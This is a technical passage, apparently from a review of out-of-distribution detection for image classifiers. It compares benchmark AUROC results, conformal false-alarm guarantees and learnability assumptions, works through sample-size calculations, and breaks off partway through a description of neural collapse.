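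## What detectors achieve, and why the theorems do not forbid it

None of these theorems concerns a particular pair of real datasets, and detectors do much better than chance on the pairs that researchers usually test. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 detection methods on four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (the usual 1,000-class version) and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset). The classifiers were mostly ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, with 50 layers for ImageNet-1K and 18 for the other datasets. Developers still compare new detectors with the results of this study.

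### Results on the standard image benchmarks

The table gives AUROC in percent for these ResNets, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it. The last two rows name the post-hoc detector with the highest result.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
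| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Best on near-OOD | 90.6 (nearest neighbour) | 81.1 (MaxLogit) | 83.7 (temperature scaling) | 78.2 (ASH) |
| Best on far-OOD | 93.5 (ViM) | 82.9 (relative Mahalanobis) | 93.9 (ASH) | 95.7 (ASH) |

"Reasonable performance" therefore means an AUROC of roughly 78% to 91% on near-OOD data and 83% to 96% on far-OOD data, for the best detector in each case. The maximum softmax probability trails the best post-hoc detector by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points on near-OOD data and by 2.8 to 10.5 points on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly partly because researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD datasets.

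Six detectors share the eight best results, and a detector that leads on one dataset can do badly on another. ASH leads on ImageNet-1K, but its AUROC on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 is only 75.3%, about 13 points less than that of the maximum softmax probability. Temperature scaling, which leads on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, is just the maximum softmax probability with the logits divided by a constant. Some detectors do worse than random scoring. For example, RankFeat, another post-hoc method, has an AUROC of 38.2% on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-200.

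Retraining the classifier helps on small datasets. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training, reaches 96.7% on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet-1K, none of the special training methods did better than the best post-hoc detector. The highest near-OOD result there, 82.2%, came from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which adds distorted versions of the training images.

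### Newer detectors

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the same datasets and the same types of network to test a detector of their own, FOLD. It measures how sharply the energy score curves when the features change. For a last layer with one weight vector $w_c$ per class, this curvature works out as

$$\sum_{c} p_c \, \lVert w_c - \bar{w} \rVert^2, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_c p_c \, w_c,$$

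where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The value is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, and it grows when the probability spreads over classes with very different weights. A high value indicates OOD data. FOLD is therefore still a measure of confidence, as the maximum softmax probability is, but it also takes account of how different the competing classes are. Before computing the probabilities, it divides the features by a power of their length, so that long feature vectors do not automatically produce high confidence.

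Park and colleagues average the AUROC over all the OOD sets for each ID dataset, without separating near from far. Across the four ID datasets, the mean is 84.4% for the maximum softmax probability (the 2016 baseline), 85.4% for energy and 86.2% for the nearest-neighbour score. FOLD, a 2026 detector, has the highest mean, 87.9%, when combined with ReAct, which clips large feature values. In these tests by FOLD's own developers, that combination beats the 2016 baseline by about 3.5 points. On ImageNet-1K alone, ASH from 2023 is ahead, with 88.7% against 88.3% for FOLD combined with ASH.

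Part of FOLD's advantage comes from using some OOD validation images to choose the power of the feature length. When Park and colleagues chose the power using ID images alone, the best mean fell to 86.2%, equal to the nearest-neighbour result.

The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of detector. In the same tests on ImageNet-1K, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 79.8% with a DenseNet and 88.1% with a RegNet, two other convolutional architectures. That 8.3-point difference is slightly larger than the 7.2-point difference between the maximum softmax probability and ASH on the standard ResNet-50. Pretraining on larger datasets can raise the results further.

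### Whether one detector leads on all data

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on small and medium-sized image datasets, using a statistical test to find groups of detectors that were indistinguishable from the best one. On VGG-13, an older convolutional network, energy and MaxLogit were the most consistent leaders when the OOD data were close to the ID data. Scores based on the geometry of the features became stronger when the OOD data were more distant. On vision transformers, a newer type of network, the leaders were mostly scores that measure how badly the main directions of the training features reproduce a new feature vector.

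These rankings use measures other than AUROC and exclude ID images that the classifier got wrong, so they can't be compared directly with the AUROC rankings above. They do agree with *One Model, Many Behaviors*, which found no detector that was best for all 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, according to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier.

The ranking changes even more on industrial images. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed food and other small objects as they fell through a sorting machine. They trained classifiers on four tasks, such as telling apart almonds or varieties of wheat, and tested 22 post-hoc detectors. The near-OOD data were other foods, and the far-OOD data were non-food objects such as glass and stones.

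GRAM, which uses correlations between activations in the network's intermediate layers, was the best detector in these tests. Averaged over the four tasks and two types of network, its AUROC was 88.1% on near-OOD data and 94.0% on far-OOD data, compared with 79.9% and 85.9% for the maximum softmax probability. In the earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, GRAM was among the weakest detectors, with an AUROC of 58.7% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and 61.7% on those for ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference to their uniform images, which give the classes more regular features and so favour detectors that use those features.

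Even here, detection failed on some objects that a person would recognise at once. On the almond task, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, GRAM also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts. The energy score reached an AUROC of only 69.3% on ordinary photographs of scenes, animals and textures, which look nothing like falling almonds. GRAM separated these photographs from the ID images almost perfectly.

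No single detector is best across medical images either. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark on which feature-based detectors lead, and a medical study in which no score beat the maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure. These comparisons cover only images, since Zhang and colleagues left language tasks to a later version of their suite.

### What the theorems rule out and what benchmarks measure

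An AUROC of 90% on ten datasets would not contradict any of the impossibility theorems, because the theorems concern worst-case performance and the benchmarks measure performance only on particular datasets.

| | Impossibility theorems | Benchmark results |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ID and OOD data | Every pair in a domain space | 22 pairs in the 2023 tests |
| Required error | As close as one likes to the lowest possible | No requirement, only a measured value |
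| Training data | Any number of ID examples, with or without a common limit | One training set of fixed size |
| Methods | Every possible algorithm | The detectors that researchers tried |

The theorems show only that each algorithm fails on at least one pair in the domain space. A detector may succeed on all 22 tested pairs and fail on a 23rd, so no finite number of successful tests can refute such a theorem. The theorems also do not show that detectors must fail on the pair of animal photographs and house-number pictures.

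A domain space containing only the 22 tested pairs would be learnable if no image could come from both members of a pair and the algorithm could return any rule. The pairs include only four ID distributions, so an algorithm could recognise which one its training images came from and return a rule stored for it. This algorithm would meet the definition of learnability even though it would be useless for a fifth ID dataset.

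Learnability also requires the error to approach the best possible value as training data grows. If no image can come from both sources, the best possible AUROC is 100%. A detector that stays at 90% is ten points short, so it fails this requirement even on that pair of sources. The benchmark results do not show that more training data would close the gap, and the ImageNet-1K classifiers had already learned from 1.2 million images.

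A rough calculation shows how large the remaining errors are. Suppose that the ID scores and the OOD scores each follow a bell curve, that the two curves have the same width, and that half of the inputs are OOD. If $A$ is the AUROC and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the lowest error rate for any threshold is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

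An AUROC of 90% corresponds to an error rate of about 18%. An AUROC of 78.2%, the best post-hoc result on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, corresponds to about 29%. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that when half of the inputs are OOD, every algorithm has an expected error rate of at least 25% on some pair of distributions with disjoint supports. The estimated error on near-OOD images is therefore higher than their lower bound, though well below the 50% error from always giving the same answer.

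Fang and colleagues proved impossibility for both AUROC and error rate, so the choice of metric does not explain why detectors succeed despite the theorems. Flaws in the test sets, such as ID objects in images labelled OOD, change the measured values but not the reasoning used to compare them with the theorems.

The tested pairs are much easier than the pairs in the proofs, and this difference needs explaining. In the example with a million randomly divided points, any detector would have an average AUROC of about 50%, because a point's position carries no information about its source. On real images, a score as simple as the maximum softmax probability often reaches 80% or 90%, which the theorems allow but do not predict.

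### Controlling false alarms without OOD data

For every ID distribution, a detector's designer can guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, without knowing anything about OOD data. This limit is one half of a full guarantee. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that sets such a limit for any detector score.

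The designer divides the ID data into a training part and a calibration part. The detector learns its score $S$ from the training part only. It then scores the $n$ calibration inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and gives each new input $x$ a conformal p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(X_i) \le S(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration inputs that meet the condition. A small p-value means that few calibration inputs score as low as $x$. If the detector flags every input with $p(x) \le t$, then for a new ID input $X$,

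$$P\big(p(X) \le t\big) \le t.$$

The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new ID input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. As *ConfHit* (2026) notes, independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The score must also be independent of the calibration inputs and the new input. A network may be more confident about images it was trained on, so calibrating on them could set the threshold too high and cause too many false alarms.

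The proof is by counting. If there are no ties, the score of an exchangeable new input is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks among all the scores. With 999 calibration inputs and $t = 0.05$, the detector flags the new input if its score is among the 50 lowest of the 1,000, which has a probability of exactly 5%, whatever the ID distribution is and however good or bad the score is. With only ten calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%, so the detector would never flag anything at the 5% level.

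The 5% limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. Once an engineer has drawn a set of 999 inputs, the detector's true false-alarm rate is fixed, and it exceeds 5% for nearly half of such sets. The rate's standard deviation across sets is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points for sets of 99 inputs. Bates and colleagues therefore developed adjusted p-values that keep the rate within the limit at every threshold at once, with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. This stronger guarantee can make the detector miss more outliers.

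Exchangeability can also fail when the ID classes stay the same but the images change, for example because a camera ages. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the ID classes to the ID test data for ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A threshold calibrated on the original images gives no guarantee for the changed images, and the detector may flag many more than 5% of them.

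There is no comparable bound on the share of OOD inputs the detector misses. A detector that ignores the image and gives it a random score also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it misses 95% of OOD inputs from every source. Limiting the misses requires either examples of the OOD data or an assumption about them. The conformal guarantee limits only $R_{\text{in}}$, so it is compatible with the impossibility theorems.

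### When OOD inputs are rare

Controlling the false-alarm rate does not ensure that most alarms are correct. In the earlier example, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% received 10,000 inputs, of which 1% were OOD, and only about one alarm in seven was correct. The table gives the full average counts:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
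| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Catching all 100 OOD inputs would raise the share of correct alarms only from 14% to 17%, because the detector would still produce 495 false alarms. If 10% of the inputs were OOD instead of 1%, the original detector would catch 800 of them with 450 false alarms, so 64% of its alarms would be correct.

Whether this detector is useful depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. It makes 515 errors, while a rule that accepts every input makes only 100, so by the error rate used in the theorems it is worse than no detector. But it reduces the share of OOD inputs among the accepted ones from 1% to about 0.2%, which could justify 575 manual checks if an undetected OOD input is dangerous.

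The usual way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter threshold for flagging, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. Krumpl and colleagues consider rejecting 5% of good items unacceptable in most applications, so they also measured the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 99% of ID inputs. Their average results for industrial images give the following numbers for the same stream.

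| Detector and OOD data | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, far-OOD | 95% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| GRAM, far-OOD | 99% | 63 | 99 | 39% |
| GRAM, near-OOD | 95% | 64 | 495 | 11% |
| GRAM, near-OOD | 99% | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Maximum softmax, near-OOD | 95% | 31 | 495 | 6% |
| Maximum softmax, near-OOD | 99% | 12 | 99 | 11% |

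GRAM's AUROC on the far-OOD data is 94.0%, but most of its alarms are false at both thresholds.

Conformal p-values can also limit the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged at or below $q$, again on average over calibration sets. The proof was necessary because all the p-values depend on the same calibration inputs. This dependence invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. With large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, Fisher's test gives a false alarm for 20.5% of clean batches instead of the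 intended 5%.

For the stream of 10,000 inputs and $q = 10\%$, the procedure can flag 100 inputs only if each has a p-value of 0.001 or less. With 999 calibration inputs, that is the smallest possible p-value, and an input gets it only by scoring below every calibration input. About ten ID inputs will score that low by chance, so about 90 of the 100 OOD inputs must too. Otherwise, the procedure will usually flag nothing. A larger calibration set allows smaller p-values and lets the procedure flag smaller groups of inputs, but the number of OOD inputs it catches still depends on how low they score.

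## Assumptions about the data that make detection provably possible

A detector trained without OOD data can have a guarantee about such data only if its designer knows something about where OOD inputs can occur. Garov and Chaudhuri proved guarantees of this kind, as did Fang and colleagues. Their assumptions exclude from the domain space the pairs of distributions that would prevent a guarantee, for instance by requiring a minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs.

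### Accepting only inputs that cannot be OOD

Most of the positive results by Garov and Chaudhuri rest on one general method, which they call the maximal zero-OOD-risk procedure. Given a training sample $S$, it considers every domain in the domain space that could have produced $S$. It accepts an input only if the input lies outside the OOD support in all of these domains:

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D \in \mathcal{D},\; S \subseteq \text{supp}(D_{\text{in}})} \text{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^{c},$$

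where supp means the support and $c$ the complement. The true domain is one of those considered, so the procedure never accepts an OOD input. All its errors are ID inputs that it flags, and a larger sample can only reduce them, because it rules out more domains.

An algorithm can check these remaining errors with fresh ID draws, as in the earlier example with whole numbers. Detection is therefore non-uniformly learnable if the errors tend to zero for every domain, and uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for all domains.

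If we assume only that the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, any point outside the sample might be OOD, so the procedure accepts only the training points. Stronger assumptions let it accept more. The table lists the assumptions that Garov and Chaudhuri studied in addition to disjoint supports. In the third column, the designer also knows an upper limit on the diameter of the ID support.

| Added assumption | ID support of any size | ID support of limited diameter | Algorithm |
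|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable | None |
| Supports more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable | Balls around training points |
| ID or OOD density is Hölder-continuous with known constants | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable | Small cells that contain training points |
| Convex ID support, two or more dimensions | Not learnable | Not learnable | None |
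| Convex ID support and an ID density, two or more dimensions | Non-uniformly learnable | Only non-uniformly learnable | Convex hull of training points |

### A known distance between the supports

Suppose that every OOD input lies more than $\tau$ from the ID support. The procedure then accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training point, since none of these can be OOD. On a line with $\tau = 0.5$ and training points at 1, 1.8 and 4, it accepts the intervals from 0.5 to 2.3 and from 3.5 to 4.5. Only a gap more than 1 wide in the ID support can contain an OOD input, so the assumption rules out OOD inputs in the arbitrarily narrow gaps that the impossibility proof uses.

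The number of training points required follows from a counting argument. Divide the region that contains the ID support into $M$ cells of diameter at most $\tau$. One training point in a cell is enough for the algorithm to accept the whole cell. Cells with a probability below $\epsilon/M$ contain less than $\epsilon$ in total, so the algorithm can afford to miss them. For any other cell, the probability that all $N$ draws miss it is at most $e^{-\epsilon N/M}$. Adding this up over at most $M$ cells shows that the ID error is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

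$$N \ge \frac{M}{\epsilon} \ln \frac{M}{\delta}.$$

(Garov and Chaudhuri print a formula without $\delta$, but this one follows from their inequality.) Bounding the diameter of the ID support also bounds $M$, which makes the result uniform. Without that bound, the ID data could form any number of distant clusters, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies. Detection is still non-uniformly learnable because, for any one distribution, some bounded region contains nearly all the probability.

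The familiar nearest-neighbour detector is closely related to this algorithm. With $k = 1$ and a distance threshold of $\tau$, it accepts exactly the union of balls. With a larger $k$, it accepts an input if at least $k$ training points lie within $\tau$. Fang and colleagues state, in a discussion rather than a numbered theorem, that this detector is consistent in this setting, meaning that its risk approaches the best possible value as the sample grows. They require learnable ID classes and a compact input space, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded.

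### Densities that change gradually

A density $f$ is Hölder-continuous if there are constants $C$ and $\gamma$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le C \lVert x-y \rVert^{\gamma}.$$

If the OOD density has this property and the supports are disjoint, the density is zero at every ID point and at most $Cr^{\gamma}$ at distance $r$ from an ID point. Very small balls around training points therefore contain little OOD probability.

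For example, if inputs lie on a line, $C = 4$, $\gamma = 1$ and the balls have radius 0.01, each ball contains at most $Cr^2 = 0.0004$ of the OOD probability. Fifty such balls cover an ID support of length 1, so the detector accepts at most 2% of OOD inputs. Smaller balls reduce this error but require more training points to cover the ID support.

If the ID density is the smooth one, it must be low near OOD inputs. The algorithm then divides the space into small cells and accepts those that contain a large enough share of the training points. It wrongly flags ID inputs that fall in sparsely filled cells, but few do.

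This assumption allows the supports to touch, so Garov and Chaudhuri present it as a possible basis for near-OOD detection. The assumption still limits how tightly OOD data can concentrate. On a line with $\gamma = 1$, a gap that contains the entire OOD distribution must be at least $2/\sqrt{C}$ wide, which is 1 for $C = 4$ and 0.02 for $C = 10{,}000$. As with $\tau$, the designer must know $C$ in advance.

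Garov and Chaudhuri argue that most standard models of natural data, including the Gaussian, are smooth enough. But a Gaussian's support is the whole space, so no OOD distribution can have a support disjoint from it. A model of the ID data therefore needs a density that is smooth and also exactly zero somewhere.

### Convex ID supports

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training sample, which is the smallest convex set containing the training points. The algorithm can therefore accept every input in this hull without accepting any OOD input.

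In one dimension, the hull is the interval between the smallest and largest training values. It excludes only ID inputs that fall beyond its two ends, and 146 draws are enough to keep the ID error at or below 5% with 95% probability. This number is the same for every distribution, so detection is uniformly learnable.

The method can fail in two dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri consider a disc with nearly all its ID probability spread evenly along the rim. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so the rest of the rim lies outside it. If 99% of the probability is on the rim, the detector flags at least 99% of ID inputs, however many training points it has.

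A different algorithm could accept the rim between training points, but this would be unsafe. Cutting a very thin slice off the disc along a straight line leaves a convex support and barely changes the sample. An OOD input could now lie on the missing piece of rim, and the algorithm would have no sign that the piece was missing. The argument then proceeds as for gaps in an interval and gives the same lower bound of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on the worst expected risk. (Garov and Chaudhuri move the slice's probability to a point outside the disc, which makes the support non-convex. Spreading it over the rest of the disc avoids this problem.)

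The hull does work if the ID distribution has a density, because the boundary of a convex set has zero volume and therefore zero probability. Every interior point eventually falls inside the hull, but the number of draws this takes depends on how much probability lies close to the boundary. No single limit on that number holds for all densities, since a density can be concentrated in tiny regions at the corners of a polygon with arbitrarily many sides. Any of these corners may be missing from the ID support, and the learner can find out which ones remain only by drawing points from them.

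A guarantee can also come from the order of the possible supports instead of their shape. Suppose the ID support is always an interval from 0 to an unknown limit of at least 1, and all OOD inputs lie above the limit. An algorithm that accepts everything up to its largest training value never accepts an OOD input, and with 60 draws its ID error is at most 5% with 95% probability. Garov and Chaudhuri extend this idea to other families of ID supports with VC dimension 1. They require one support in the family that contains no OOD inputs in any domain, such as the interval from 0 to 1 here. Their example with one missing whole number has no such support, so its VC dimension of 1 does not make it uniformly learnable.

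### Restrictions on the distributions and the input space

Fang and colleagues obtained positive results by restricting the domain space in other ways.

**Finitely many ID distributions.** If the input space is bounded and the list of possible ID distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when the compatibility condition described earlier holds. The excess risk can then fall almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, so halving it takes a little more than four times as many examples. Fang and colleagues justify assuming a finite list on the grounds that researchers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But as with the benchmark's four ID datasets, the guarantee covers only the distributions on the list.

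**Bounded densities.** In another domain space, an even mixture of the ID and OOD distributions has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere, relative to a fixed finite reference measure. Detection is learnable if some permitted rule makes no errors and the set of rules has a finite Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to several classes. The rate is again nearly $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A simple algorithm shows why this works when the only decision is to accept or flag. Among the rules that accept the whole training sample, choose the one that accepts the smallest volume. The correct rule is among the candidates, so the chosen rule accepts no more volume than the correct one. Any OOD region that it accepts is therefore no larger than the ID region that it flags. The ID density is at least $2/b$ throughout its region and the OOD density is at most $2b$, so

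$$R_{\text{out}} \le b^2 R_{\text{in}}.$$

With $b = 2$, an ID error of 1% limits the OOD error to 4%. The algorithm can control OOD errors through ID errors because the two distributions together fill the space. This requires OOD data to cover all the space that ID data leave free, without concentrating heavily anywhere. A source that produces only one kind of unfamiliar image does not meet this requirement unless the reference volume excludes all other unfamiliar images.

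**Finite input spaces.** Fang and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks, alone or combined with the softmax or energy score, some architecture makes detection learnable in the separate space if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The network must be large enough to represent the required divisions of the inputs. With a single ID class, they showed that the hypothesis space must contain every rule, except perhaps the one that flags every input.

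Digital images meet this condition, but the counting argument uses one cell for each possible image, so the resulting sample size is too large to be practical.

### Gaussian classes

A guarantee of a different kind comes from Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*. They assume that the inputs follow the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score, with equally common classes. Their ideal detector accepts an input if the ID density there exceeds a threshold. They proved that a score they call GEM makes exactly the same decisions when the thresholds correspond:

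$$S_{\text{GEM}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_j)\right).$$

This is the energy score with Mahalanobis distances in place of the network's logits. Up to a constant, it equals the logarithm of the ID density. The other scores may not follow the density, even when the classifier is perfect. The table shows this for two classes on a line with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. The energy score in the table uses the logits of a linear classifier that gives the correct class probabilities.

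| Input | ID density, relative to $x = 2$ | Maximum softmax | Energy | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$ (a class mean) | 1 | 0.9997 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| $x = 0$ (between the classes) | 0.27 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| $x = 6$ (far outside) | 0.0003 | above 0.9999 | 10.0 | −8.0 |

The softmax and energy scores rank the distant input above the class mean. The Mahalanobis score orders these three inputs correctly, but it depends only on the distance to the nearest class mean. It therefore gives $x = 0$ and $x = 4$ the same score, although the density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute to it.

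Morteza and Li applied the same model to the features of real networks instead of to images. They tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against six OOD datasets. GEM's average AUROC was 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 82.7% on CIFAR-100, matching the Mahalanobis score to one decimal place. The maximum softmax probability reached 90.9% and 75.5%. GEM is optimal under the model, but on CIFAR-10 the energy score had a better FPR95, 33.0% compared with GEM's 37.2%.

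The near-tie with the Mahalanobis score is unsurprising, because summing the contributions of all $K$ classes instead of taking the largest raises the score by at most $\log K$, or 4.6 for 100 classes. By comparison, half the squared distance from an ID input to its own class mean averages 64 under the Gaussian model with 128 features.

The Gaussian assumption greatly reduces what the detector has to learn. With ten classes and 100 features, the detector has to estimate 1,000 numbers for the means and 5,050 for the covariance matrix, and a moderate training set is enough for this. But the theorem shows only that GEM matches a density threshold, not that OOD inputs have low density. Tests of real features have also contradicted the Gaussian model.

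### How many training examples the guarantees need

The union of balls makes no assumption about the form of the ID distribution, so its guarantee is a better test of whether separation alone can explain practical success. Suppose the ID data lie in the unit cube and $\tau = 0.5$. In $n$ dimensions, a grid cell with side $s$ has diameter $s\sqrt{n}$, so the grid needs $2\sqrt{n}$ cells along each side, rounded up, to keep the diameter of each cell at most $\tau$. The last column below uses the formula for $N$ with $\epsilon = \delta = 5\%$.

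| Dimensions | Cells along each side | Cells in total | Training examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 935 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 690,000 |
| 10 | 7 | 280 million | 130 billion |
| 100 | 20 | $20^{100}$, about $10^{130}$ | about $10^{134}$ |

ImageNet-1K's 1.2 million training images would be enough in five dimensions but not in six, where the formula requires about 4 million images. Even a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions.

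These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and a grid divides a cube inefficiently. But even the minimum number of training points is impractical in 100 dimensions. A ball of radius 0.5 has a volume of about $2 \times 10^{-70}$, so if the ID data are uniform in the cube, the balls need at least about $5 \times 10^{69}$ training points to cover 95% of it.

A better algorithm can't avoid the problem for all separated pairs either. The cube has $2^{100}$ corners, all at least 1 apart, so any division of them into ID and OOD points satisfies the assumption for $\tau = 0.5$. By the no-free-lunch argument, every algorithm limited to $4 \times 10^{29}$ draws has an expected risk of at least 25% on one of these divisions when half of the test inputs are OOD.

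The convex hull requires similarly large samples. The hull of $N$ points in a ball is covered by $N$ balls with at most half the radius. In 100 dimensions, each of these has at most $2^{-100}$ of the original volume. If the ID data are uniform in the large ball, the hull of 1.2 million training points contains at most about $10^{-24}$ of the ID probability mass.

The smoothness results depend even more strongly on dimension. The proof needs smaller cells to reach a lower OOD error, and when $\gamma = 1$ the cell diameter is proportional to the permitted error. Halving that error therefore multiplies the number of cells by about 4 in two dimensions and by about $10^{30}$ in 100 dimensions.

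Low effective dimension is one of two properties of the data that can make the sample size reasonable. If the ID data lie on a flat unit square inside a 100-dimensional space, nine cells of diameter at most 0.5 cover them, and 935 training points suffice. The algorithm does not need the square's location, because it uses only distances between points.

The other is wide separation. Two random points in the 100-dimensional cube are about 4.1 apart on average. If $\tau$ is 5, the ball of radius $\tau$ around one typical training point already contains more than 99.9% of uniform ID data. The important comparison is between $\tau$ and the distance from a new ID input to its nearest training example.

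*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses a similar simplicity assumption to guarantee that a classifier's labels remain correct on new data. If the true labels and the learned rule each depend on only a few features, the rule still works on any new distribution that matches the training distribution on those features, even if the other features change. A second version replaces the few features with a low-dimensional subspace. These results do not provide a way to flag unfamiliar inputs, and an input can belong to a new class while looking ordinary in every feature the classifier uses.

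### Non-uniform learnability as an explanation

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that non-uniform learnability "may be a factor" in the practical success of detectors. Detection is often non-uniformly learnable even when it is not uniformly learnable, so a theorem that rules out uniform learnability does not rule out good results on each dataset separately. But several features of practical detection do not fit this explanation.

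The guarantee for a non-uniform learner applies only once its own stopping test is met, but training sets have a fixed size. If an engineer has 50,000 images and the test requires more, the guarantee does not cover the rule learned so far. The union of balls would still accept no OOD inputs, but it might also flag almost every ID input as OOD.

The positive result depends on the distance $\tau$, which is also unknown in practice and cannot be determined from ID data. In the impossibility proof with narrow gaps, the OOD point always lies at some positive distance from the ID support, so every domain in the proof satisfies the separation assumption for some $\tau$. If the designer knows only that a positive separation exists, the proof therefore applies unchanged, and detection is not even non-uniformly learnable.

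Practical detectors set their thresholds differently from the algorithms in the proofs. The union-of-balls algorithm fixes a radius that excludes OOD inputs, and its ID error falls as data accumulate. An engineer using the nearest-neighbour score usually fixes the ID error instead, which determines the radius.

The nearest-neighbour detector works fairly well on benchmark data without the separation that the theorem would need at the detector's threshold distance. Let $r$ be the threshold distance at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. If every OOD input were more than $r$ from all training examples in feature space, the detector would accept none of them and its AUROC would be at least 95%. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, its average AUROC on far-OOD data was between 82.4% and 93.2% for the four ID datasets. For each ID dataset, at least one far-OOD set must therefore contain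 images within $r$ of a training example.

The softmax and energy scores are less closely related to the proofs, since neither measures whether the training examples cover the region around an input. Fang and colleagues describe their theorems on networks as theoretical support for these scores. The theorems show that a large enough network can represent a suitable rule and that some algorithm can find it under the stated conditions, but they do not show that ordinary training on ID labels finds it.

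The suggestion by Garov and Chaudhuri is more useful than an impossibility result alone because it distinguishes the lack of a common sample size from failure on a particular dataset. For a given pair of distributions and a known $\tau$, researchers can measure the difficulty by estimating how many training examples are needed before most new ID inputs lie within $\tau$ of one. Some datasets may need few examples and others far more than anyone could collect. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their positive results generally fall short of explaining practical success across diverse applications and benchmarks.

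The explanation is weakest for near-OOD data, where separation is small or absent. Fang and colleagues note that the distributions in some near-OOD tasks may overlap, in which case their impossibility theorems apply. They describe when near-OOD detection is feasible as an open theoretical question. The smoothness results cover supports that touch, but only if the smooth density falls to zero at the border. For a cat-and-dog classifier that receives photographs of foxes, this would mean that no image could be ambiguous between a dog and a fox. It would also mean that either foxes become rarer as they look more like dogs, or dogs become rarer as they look more like foxes.

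## Whether trained networks separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones

Covering the ID data with training examples is impractical in the high-dimensional space of pixels, but detectors use a trained network's features or logits instead. If the network maps ID images into a few tight groups and other images elsewhere, a modest training set may be enough to cover the ID data. There is good evidence that networks form these tight groups. It is less certain that they map other images elsewhere, because ordinary training never requires it.

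### Neural collapse

If a classifier goes on training after it has stopped making errors on its training set, the features just before its output layer tend to settle into a regular pattern known as neural collapse. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, list its four properties:

- The features of each class gather closely around the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
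- The output layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
- The classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest.

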